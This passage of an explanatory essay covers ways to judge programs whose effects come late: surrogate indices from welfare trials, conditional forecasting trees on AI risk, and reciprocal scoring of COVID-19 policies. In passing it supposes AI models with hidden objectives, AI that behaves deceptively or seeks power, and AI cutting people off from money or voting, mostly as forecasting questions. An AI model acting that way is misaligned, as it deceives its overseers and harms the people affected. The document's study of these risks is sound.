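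The comparability assumption held up less well. Employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate was still accurate, probably because a shortfall that affects participants and controls equally disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's.

The estimate depends far more on the assumptions than on the data. Without surrogacy, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range runs from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against long trials, so that the next job-training program could use one.

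### Early winners and late winners

Early results can also mislead a funder choosing between programs. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties emphasized training more. Hotz, Imbens and Klerman (2006), in *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components*, found that the work-first approach did better in the short term but that training was relatively more beneficial later. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, an earlier version of their analysis, concluded that the advantage of the work-first programs disappeared in later years. A funder that chose based on employment after one year would have picked work-first. Athey and colleagues report that a single index accurately predicted how the late effects differed between the counties, a good reason to prefer an index to a raw count of early jobs.

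How long a funder must wait also depends on what it wants to know. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, used GAIN data to estimate employment in the ninth year alone, which is harder than estimating an average that includes the early quarters. Their estimate was closer to the truth with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and it improved again when they added data on earnings and welfare receipt to the employment data. A funder that wants to know how people are doing at the end of the period may therefore need several years of data instead of 18 months.

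Additional measures help because each is a noisy sign of something nobody observes directly, such as how firmly a person is attached to working life. Lal and colleagues show that noise shrinks the estimate toward zero. If *k* early measures each equal the hidden quantity plus independent noise, the method recovers this fraction of the true effect:

*kσ*ₛ² ÷ (*kσ*ₛ² + *σ*ₑ²),

where *σ*ₛ² is the variance of the hidden quantity and *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, one measure recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%.

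### Tests on other programs

Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the method on nine randomized trials in developing countries (*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, 2023). The programs included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming pills in Kenya, and the trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, they hid the late results, learned the prediction rule from the control group, and compared their estimate with the effect the trial had measured.

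On average, the estimates were about 0.05 standard deviations too low, where a standard deviation measures the spread of the outcome in the control group. The real effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, so the estimates captured only about half of the benefit. Bernard and colleagues fitted the rule in five ways, with and without background data, and the estimates were too low on average every time.

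They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That works on average but not for any one program, because the errors varied a lot. If the errors follow a bell curve, a program with the average effect of 0.105 could easily get an estimate from about −0.12 to 0.23. The estimates also had standard errors about half as large as those of the full trials, so a wrong estimate can look precise.

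The estimates are probably low partly because they omit some pathways. Deworming may raise adult income through schooling, which the researchers can measure, and through social skills, which they can't. If both effects are positive, leaving one out makes the total too small. The prediction rules also pulled everyone's estimates toward the average, which narrowed the estimated gap between the treated and control groups.

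The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for individual people ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 across the rules, but the rules with high correlations did not give noticeably better estimates of the program's effect. Something can predict an outcome well without being changed by the program. For example, the reputation of a research team's leader may be an excellent predictor of whether a project succeeds, but a grant doesn't change that reputation, so the funder can't use it to measure what the money achieved. A good milestone has to be something that the grant changes and that in turn changes the final outcome.

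Bernard and colleagues also found signs that errors were larger for complex programs and over longer gaps, but they had too few programs to be sure. Their test was easier than real use in one respect, because the past records came from the same trial, which makes it much more plausible that they were comparable. Researchers also tend to run long follow-ups when the early results look promising. A ministry that expects a true effect of 6 points from a scheme like these programs should expect an index to show roughly 3 and set the threshold in its prediction accordingly.

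Online companies have reported better results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that the decisions Netflix would have made from 14 days of data matched those it would have made from effects measured on day 63 about 95% of the time. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates that used more than a month of data were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But these gaps are weeks or months, and it is easier to match a decision about launching a feature than to match the size of its effect.

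*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change from positive to negative over time, or the reverse. In one exception, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

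The experts also agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on, and that pursuing the early measure can make it useless. A company might notice that people who return after 7 days tend to still be using its product after 60, and start sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Returns at 7 days would go up but, as Goodhart's law predicts, they would no longer be a sign that people liked the product.

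The newest proposal predicts a program's late effects from the early and late effects of past programs, instead of from the link between people's early and late results. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. Their method takes a new experiment's effects over its first 20 days, finds past experiments that began similarly, and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. It does not require every effect to pass through the early measures, because the late results of similar past programs include any effects that bypassed those measures. The method predicted better than the index methods they compared it with.

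The drawback is that each past experiment supplies only one data point, however many people took part. Hartog and colleagues need at least as many completed experiments as there are early measures in the rule, and usually far more. Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have a large and representative set of long experiments, even though big platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. They conclude that validating an index requires running at least some long experiments.

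### Why nobody can run the method on the invented AI grant

For the invented test of hidden objectives, the early measure would be "developers adopt the test" and the late outcome would be "AI causes less harm by 2040". Athey and colleagues could compare early and late results for 13,725 people. To make a similar comparison, the funder would need records of earlier cases in which developers did or did not adopt a safety test, and of the harm that followed. No such records exist, because no AI catastrophe on the scale of the 2040 prediction has happened. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and a global catastrophe would affect all of them at once.

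Both assumptions would be doubtful anyway. Surrogacy fails if the grant affects safety in ways that adoption doesn't capture. For example, a company whose model passes the test might feel safe releasing it even though it is dangerous in some other way. Comparability fails if models change so much between 2028 and 2035 that the test no longer finds hidden objectives. The funder also has no equivalent of GAIN's 1,040 controls, who showed how many people would have found work without the program, so it can't tell how many developers would have adopted another team's test without the grant.

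The formula is still useful even though the funder doesn't know *γ*. If the grant works only through adoption, its late effect is *γ* times its effect on adoption. The late effect is therefore zero if no developer uses the test, whatever *γ* is. So a "no" on the adoption prediction in 2030 is strong evidence that the grant achieved nothing by this route, while a "yes" shows only that it may have achieved something. The funder can also compare two grants for equally good tests without knowing *γ*, as long as it is positive and the same for both. A team that persuades four developers to adopt its test has probably done more than one that persuades two.

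A funder could also measure some of the links in the middle of the chain. It could recruit 40 auditing teams, give a random half of them the new test, and count how many teams in each half find the objectives that researchers planted in a set of models. That would estimate how much the test improves detection, at least for planted objectives. The funder could also record, for 30 older safety tools, whether developers adopted each one within two years and whether it changed a release decision within five. This would be a small version of the DoorDash record, limited by companies' silence about their reasons and perhaps by having too few tools that anyone adopted.

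The last link, from changed decisions to less harm, would still depend on argument and on experts' judgment of which early events matter. But the lesson about missing pathways can improve the wording of the earlier predictions. A developer could report running the test after only a token run, so instead of counting such reports, the funder could predict, "By June 30, 2030, at least one of the five named developers will state in a published safety report that the test revealed a hidden objective that its other checks had missed." A "yes" would be much stronger evidence than adoption alone, because a developer would have learned something it needed to know before deciding on a release. Since a company might keep such a finding private, a "no" would be weaker evidence than it is for adoption.

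## Finding near-term questions that bear on AI risk: conditional trees

No past records show whether changing release decisions reduces harm from AI, so a funder who wants to judge that link can ask experts which early events would change their minds about the long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between May 2022 and October 2023. It interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and measured how much the answers to the most promising questions would change forecasts of human extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results.

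### Why a question needs its own score

Forecasting tournaments reward accurate answers, but usually nobody checks whether the questions are worth asking. Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a serious gap. Organizers choose early warning signs by hunch, and a forecaster can win by correctly predicting events that would change nobody's plans. The proposed remedy is to score the questions separately, before anyone knows the answers.

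They illustrate the idea with two invented "conditional trees", diagrams that show how the probabilities of later events depend on earlier ones. One tree starts with a 50% chance that AI will score above 70% on a test of programming skill by 2030. If it does, there is a 45% chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045; otherwise the chance is 10%. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if both happen, 8% if only the programming score does, 5% if only the growth does and 1% if neither does. Learning the programming result would therefore change the estimated risk from 7.4% to 13.4% if AI passes 70%, or to 1.4% if it doesn't.

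The other tree starts by asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The later probabilities are the same whether or not they win, so the risk stays at 9%. Both opening questions are easy to resolve, and a skilled forecaster could earn a good Brier score on either, but only the programming question helps anyone think about AI.

Karger and colleagues measure the difference with an "Evidence Ratio":

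*Evidence Ratio* = (gap between the average forecasts after "yes" and after "no") ÷ (typical spread among forecasters within each branch).

If forecasters in each branch of the AI tree typically differ by 4 points, the programming question's ratio is 12 ÷ 4, or 3. The baseball question's ratio is zero. The ratio is higher for questions whose answers would bring forecasters closer together, but it ignores how likely each answer is. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that a question about it would almost certainly teach forecasters nothing. The 2024 study therefore used a measure that includes the probability of each answer.

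### Building a tree in an hour

The institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 people with expertise in AI or its risks. It found the experts through its funder and its own contacts, and they were unusually worried about AI. Thirteen of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, that would raise that probability the most. After choosing the best event, or combining several, the interviewee estimated the probability again, assuming the event had happened. The interviewee repeated this for a later date, often 2050, and then for a third, building a path of increasingly strong warnings.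 For example, a person might start at 10%, rise to 15% if the 2030 event happened, and reach 30% if the 2050 event happened too.

The institute's staff wrote the resolution criteria for the experts. They drafted several versions of each question, looked for cases in which it would resolve the wrong way, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer nearly certain. For example, one expert worried about AI systems shutting many people out of control over their own lives. The staff turned this into a question that resolves yes if any one of several thresholds is met. One is that, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have cut off at least 1% of the population from their financial assets for a year. Another is that they will have kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

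Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of more likely but less striking ones. The interviewers suspected that their technique encouraged this, and that the 10% minimum might be too low.

### Measuring informativeness

The informativeness of a question is how far its answer is expected to move one's probability for the long-run outcome. If *p* is the current probability, *q* is the chance of "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities after "yes" and "no", the simplest version is

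*expected shift* = *q* × |*p*₁ − *p*| + (1 − *q*) × |*p*₀ − *p*|.

Suppose a funder estimates the long-run risk at 10%. Question A is equally likely to resolve "yes" or "no", and the answer would move the estimate to 12% or 8%, so the expected shift is 2 percentage points. Question B has a 20% chance of "yes", which would move the estimate to 30%, while "no" would move it to 5%. Its expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 points, so B is four times as informative as A.

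A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For B, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, the chance of a warning event at 20% and the risk after that event at 10% has made a mistake, because the event alone would contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2%, more than the total risk they gave. The forecasters in the study often made this error at first, and the survey software asked them to revise.

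McCaslin and colleagues use a different formula, taken from information theory. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when an outcome is certain and greatest at 50%:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The score is the share of that uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove:

*score* = [*H*(*p*) − *q* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)] ÷ *H*(*p*).

Question A scores 0.7% and question B scores 13.6%. B is now about twenty times as informative as A, rather than four times, because the score grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is small.

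The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose question C has a 1% chance of "yes", which would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 60%, while "no" would lower it to about 9.5%. Its expected shift is only 1 point, half that of A, but it scores 2.4%, more than three times as much as A. The study's formula therefore gives high scores to questions about rare events that would greatly change the estimate. A funder that must decide next year may prefer the expected shift, because question C will almost certainly resolve "no" and barely change the estimate.

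### How the new questions compared with popular ones

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the new questions. Partly based on their answers, the institute chose a small set for closer study and later added two more, which brought the number of new questions in the final comparison to 13. The same forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each. They also rated ten popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster by 2028.

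Among questions that resolve by about 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions that both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 experts rated.

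| Question, in brief | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting or travel by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers disable a costly AI system by 2050 because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
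| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned with human aims | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a long, strict Turing test before 2030 | Website | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human experts on a broad exam by 2040 | Website | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The ninefold advantage comes entirely from the superforecasters, who on average gave AI a 0.25% chance of causing extinction. The experts, whose average was 17%, rated only two of the website questions. They ranked the one about matching human experts third out of 13, ahead of most questions from the interviews. People who already worry about AI may find the popular questions more useful than the ninefold figure suggests.

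The top score among the 2030 questions also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of money or voting, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer scored 25%. The other seven would on average hardly have changed their estimates. Even without that answer, the published averages imply that the new 2030 questions would be about six times as informative as the popular ones.

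The selection process probably explains part of the advantage too. The institute included two interview questions chosen at random from those that had done badly in the quick round. The superforecasters gave them 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the most informative website questions. Writing many questions and discarding most of them may matter as much as interviewing experts. A funder could do the same with questions its own staff propose.

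Even the best questions leave most of the uncertainty in place, and the experts found the early ones particularly weak. Their scores averaged 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070. These scores reflect the conflict between rigor and relevance, because the questions that would change the experts' minds the most are the ones a funder would have to wait longest to resolve. The superforecasters' scores showed no such gap between early and late questions.

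### Whether people really would change their minds

All of these scores depend on people's own statements about what they would believe after an event that hasn't happened. The same superforecasters had answered most of the questions in the quick round two months earlier, so McCaslin and colleagues could check whether the statements were stable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03, or almost zero. In the quick round, every forecaster gave a score of zero to a question about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years, but the same question ranked second in the slower round.

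The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk also changed. When seven of them later estimated the risk under sixteen combinations of four events, their average starting estimate was 0.94%, up from about 0.25%. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, perhaps because of news about AI or because they had thought harder about the scenarios. So a few months and some extra thought moved the group's average more than most of the 2030 questions would be expected to.

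A better test would compare the predicted shifts with real ones. The institute suggests asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. It also put its extinction question, four conditional versions of that question, and four of the most informative early questions on a public page, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). If one of the four events happens, anyone can check whether forecasts of extinction move as far as the conditional forecasts implied.

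*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured actual shifts in forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, with AI models instead of experts writing the early questions. For each of 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, eight language models each proposed an event that would resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers then compared the Polymarket question's average price in the 24 hours before the event resolved with its average in the 24 hours after. The best model's questions yielded an average of 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the moment of the largest price change. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than the random moment. Scores rose closely with general ability, so newer models may do better.

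For a question writer, the most useful finding is that a small change in wording can make a question much less informative. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. One model generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated a question about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on October 25 and the market price moved sharply. Charges followed four days later, after traders had already taken the news into account. The looser question scored 0.135 bits and the stricter one 0.002. A funder that adds conditions to make a question more certain can delay its resolution until after people have changed their minds.

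Those two figures cover only the price change that happened. A question's informativeness also depends on how far the price would have moved after the other answer. Nobody can observe that, so Dai and colleagues rate each model by its average across many questions. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, which adds noise. Nobody can run the same test on extinction by 2100, because people who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they won.

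### Questions that separate rival views

In the 2024 study, if no highly capable and aligned AI system existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The superforecasters may have reasoned that such a world probably has no highly capable AI at all. If a funder had recorded only "no aligned AI by 2070" as a warning sign, its advisors would draw opposite conclusions from it.

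*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that people hold different models of how the world works, so a shared list of conditional questions can leave out whatever drives a particular person's view. It suggests trying out another person's whole model by filling it in with one's own probabilities. At a funder, a skeptical colleague could fill in the grant officer's tree, and the officer could then fill in the skeptic's.

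The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for early questions that would bring the two sides together, with little success. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk searched for such questions. One of the best that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap.

Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament suggest the same thing. Karger and colleagues' 2025 article on the tournament reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts had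 done about equally well overall. One would expect this if most of the early questions weren't about what the two groups disagreed on.

The tournament's forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks had little to do with their disagreements about AI's impact. The institute was told that these findings helped prompt Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better benchmarks.

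Some questions help to decide between rival views because the two sides expect different answers. The experts in the 2024 study gave a 66% chance that, by 2030, developers or other specialists would conclude after a costly incident that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. The superforecasters gave 32%. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought each group equally likely to be right should give the experts' view 67% after a "yes" and 33% after a "no". The answer would barely change the experts' estimate of extinction, but it would help an undecided funder choose whom to believe. A funder should therefore record each advisor's probability for the early event and how much the event would change that advisor's estimate of the long-term risk.

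### Writing predictions for a whole strategy

Knowing the answer to a question about the state of the world rarely helps a funder judge one grant. If AI systems did shut millions of people out of their bank accounts, the funder would have a reason to spend more on almost all AI safety work, but the event wouldn't help it choose between the invented test for hidden objectives and a training program for researchers.

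The funder can fix this by changing the outcome at the end of the tree. Instead of asking how an early answer would move the risk of extinction, it can ask how the answer would move the estimated value of the grants in one strategy. Suppose ten of its grants, including the $1 million for the invented test, share the strategy of giving developers tests for hidden objectives that will influence their release decisions. It could then write:

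"By June 30, 2028, at least one of five named developers will publicly cite a test for hidden objectives, whoever built the test, as a reason for delaying, restricting or canceling a release (33%)."

The grant's estimated value was a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, assuming a one-in-six chance that a result would change a release decision once developers were using the test. A "yes" would show that developers act on such tests, so the officer might raise that chance to one in three, which doubles the grant's value. After a "no", the officer might lower it to one in twelve, which halves the value. If the chance of a "yes" is one in three, these updates average to the original one in six (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/12 = 1/6). On average, the answer would move the grant's estimated value up or down by 0.67 in a million.

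The milestone prediction gave the team an 85% chance of releasing its test. A release raises the grant's value to about 1.18 in a million and a failure lowers it to zero, so the expected size of the change is 0.3 in a million. The strategy-level question is therefore more than twice as informative about whether the grant was a good idea, and it also bears on the other nine grants.

The funder still needs the milestone prediction, because another team's test could make the strategy-level prediction come true even if the grantee produced nothing. Each grant's write-up could therefore name the strategy-level question the grant depends on, estimate the grant's value under each possible answer, and add one or two predictions about the grantee. If ten grants share the same strategy-level questions, the Long-Term Future Fund manager's figure of five to ten hours for wording them comes to 30 to 60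 minutes per grant.

Some strategy-level questions are misleading because the funder's own grants affect the answer. Suppose the question is whether anyone will find a hidden objective in a released model by 2030. Better tests make a "yes" more likely even if models are no more dangerous, and a "no" might only mean nobody looked. Asking about a rate reduces the problem: "Of the first ten released models that outside teams audit after January 2028, at least two will have a hidden objective the developer had missed." More audits would not push that answer toward "yes", though better audits still could.

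The officer should also record in advance whether each possible answer would count for or against renewing the grant. If existing tools find nearly all the objectives that researchers plant in models, that supports the strategy by showing that the task is feasible, but it weakens the case for the invented grant because developers have less need of another test. Without this record, an officer could cite either a high or a low detection rate as a reason to renew.

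The grant runs until the end of 2028, so the funder will have the answer to its strategy-level question in time for the renewal decision. The officer can then re-estimate the grant's value and compare it with the 2027 estimate. If the answer was "no" and the officer still puts the value at one in a million, they should have to explain what else has changed.

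## Predicting effects that can never be observed: reciprocal scoring of COVID-19 policies

When the funder of the invented test re-estimates the grant's value in 2028, it will know what developers did after the grant but not what they would have done without it. Governments have the same problem when they judge a policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe asking skilled forecasters in the summer of 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. No event could ever show which forecasts were right, so they rewarded the forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, to encourage careful answers.

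### Why comparing two conditional forecasts fails

Governments are more likely to impose mask mandates when many people are dying. So the difference between two conditional forecasts, deaths if there is a mandate and deaths if there isn't, doesn't measure the mandate's effect on deaths.

Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be mild or severe. Without a mandate it kills 200,000 people if it is mild and 400,000 if it is severe, and a mandate cuts either figure by 10%. The government imposes a mandate in 20% of mild epidemics and 80% of severe ones. The correct forecasts are then:

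- With a mandate, the epidemic is probably severe: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 deaths.
- Without a mandate, it is probably mild: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000 deaths.

Subtracting one forecast from the other makes the mandate appear to kill 84,000 people, although it saves lives in both kinds of epidemic. Better forecasters would not help, because both forecasts are already exactly right. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the same warning about betting markets on health measures.

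Karger and colleagues therefore ask instead how many people will die if the government imposes the mandate immediately, with everything else the same at that moment. The government's reasons for acting no longer matter, so a mandate isn't a sign of a severe epidemic. In the example, the forecast is 270,000 deaths with an immediate mandate and 300,000 with no mandate at all, which gives the correct estimate of 30,000 deaths prevented.

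The policy has to start immediately. The effect of a mandate imposed a year later would depend on how the epidemic had developed by then, so forecasters would have to average over every way it could have developed.

The choice of baseline also matters. Karger and colleagues compared each policy with a forecast of deaths under current conditions, which includes the chance that the government will adopt the policy later anyway. In the example, that baseline is 282,000 deaths, so the mandate appears to save only 12,000 lives. This comparison suits a government deciding whether to act now or leave the matter open, but it understates the mandate's full effect. Karger and colleagues note that a further forecast, for a world without the policy, would separate that full effect from the effect of acting now.

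The reworded question measures the right thing, but nobody can resolve it, because one of the two forecasts will always be about an outcome that didn't happen.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters whom nobody will score have little reason to spend hours on research. For outcomes that will eventually become known, a funder could promise to score people later, but that can distort their answers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a volcano that may erupt in the next 20 years. If it erupts, the forecast resolves at once, and if it doesn't, the forecaster waits 20 years. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10%, but cares half as much about a score that comes in 20 years, gets the best expected Brier score, after that discount, by writing 18%. The paper also reports strong evidence from a real tournament that forecasters misreport when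 the incentives favor it.

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a score within days. The organizer divides forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the *other* team's median, measured by squared error. If one team's median forecast is 255,000 deaths under a mask mandate, someone on the other team who forecast 260,000 earns more than someone who forecast 300,000.

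Reciprocal scoring rewards honesty if each forecaster expects the other team to be looking for the truth, because her best guess about their answer is then her best guess about the truth. Honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own forecast.

In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. All three writing 500 million is an equilibrium, but so is all three writing 0, because anyone who switched to 500 million alone would lose the prize.

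Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers with several assumptions. Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does. The prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win only by working hard too.

That argument depends on a prize that requires all three to match. Under the rule that Karger and colleagues used, one honest person has much less influence. If eleven members of a twelve-person team write 0 and Anna writes 500 million, the team's median is still 0, and the other team does best by writing 0. So forecasters need to believe that most of the other team is honest.

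The paper's formal model offers some reassurance by assuming that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. Let *t* be a forecaster's estimate of the truth, *m* the average she expects from the others, *α* the weight she gives to the truth and *π* the weight of the prize. Her best forecast is

*f* = (*αt* + *πm*) ÷ (*α* + *π*).

Suppose *α* is 1, *π* is 9, and everyone's research points to 500 million. A forecaster who expects the others to write 0 writes 50 million. But if the others think the same way, they will also write 50 million, so she should write 95 million, and so on until everyone reaches 500 million. In theory, even a slight concern for the truth is enough to bring everyone to that number. In practice, people might stop after a step or two, and the model also assumes that everyone's information is right on average.

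### The test on questions with answers

To test whether the method reduces accuracy, the researchers needed questions that would resolve. In June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the price of oil, COVID-19 cases in New York City, vaccinations in India and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, mainly for failed attention checks, rushed surveys and contradictory answers, 1,284 of these recruits remained. The study also included 17 superforecasters.

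The researchers randomly assigned the 1,284 people to three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. The paper calls this Brier scoring because the penalty is a squared error. The researchers told the reciprocal group that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the superforecasters' forecasts. The control group could win $100 only by lottery.

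| Group | People | Error in the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are medians, and lower is better. Zero is the control group's mean, which is much worse than its median because of a few very bad forecasters. On the main measure, the error in each person's central forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40) and better than no scoring (*p* = 0.001).

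On the secondary measure, which also counts the low and high estimates people gave to show their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than Brier scoring (*p* = 0.03). The result on the main measure doesn't prove that the two methods are equally accurate either. The standard errors were about 0.05 for each group, so the study could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment did not test the two-team design. The participants predicted a panel they had reason to think was far better than they were, and the superforecasters were not trying to predict the participants. People have a clearer reason to be honest when they are predicting someone who probably knows the answer than when they are predicting a team of equals.

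The instructions may also explain much of the reciprocal group's performance. The researchers told this group that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann's review finds that telling people that honesty will maximize their reward makes their answers more accurate, even when nobody explains the payment rule. The experiment therefore shows that a score based on other people's forecasts can motivate ordinary participants, but is weaker evidence about what two rival teams of experts would do.

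### Thirteen policies and two teams

For the policy tournament, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. Members worked alone for the first four days of the two-week contest, then could see and discuss their own team's forecasts. They forecast total American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 as things stood, and then deaths in 2020 if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two bundles. For five of these 13 options, they also forecast deaths in 2021.

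| Policy | Estimated deaths averted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 |
| Free high-quality masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
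| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The teams largely agreed. The rank correlation between their estimates for 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both ranked the policies in the same order. The estimates were also consistent with each other. The three measures in the short-term bundle would save 64,750 lives if their effects added up, but the forecasters estimated that the bundle would save 48,000, as one would expect if masks matter less when people stay at home.

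The order of the estimated effects is more reliable than their exact sizes. The table appears to give the median of the forecasters' individual estimates of the reduction. Subtracting the group's median forecast under a mask mandate from its median baseline forecast gives 30,000 lives saved instead of 20,750. A ministry that wanted to use such figures in a cost-benefit analysis should decide beforehand how to calculate them.

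Only the two baseline forecasts could resolve, and both were far too low. The group's median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by September 29. The forecasters had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year. The error for 2020 was about twice the estimated effect of the strongest policy.

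A poor baseline doesn't necessarily make the ranking of policies wrong. If a mask mandate prevents 7.4% of deaths, it saves about 21,000 people if 280,000 would otherwise die and 28,000 if 379,000 would, and the estimates for the other policies scale up in the same way. But the forecasters may have missed something that affects some policies more than others, such as how widely the virus would spread in winter, when people gather indoors.

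### Comparing the ranking with later studies

Karger and colleagues checked the ranking against later research on similar policies. In a study of 114 areas in Europe, Sharma and colleagues found that limits on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. The forecasters had ranked the ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom and the mask mandate above both kinds of closure. Later studies also found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths, which fits the low rank the forecasters gave it.

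The clearest mismatch is over stay-at-home orders. The forecasters rated them the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that they worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most of the real ones in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests instead that the scientists measured what such orders add once shops and schools have already closed, whereas the forecasters counted everything that staying at home achieves. Either could be right, but if definitions can explain a mismatch, a match could also be an accident of how the policies were defined.

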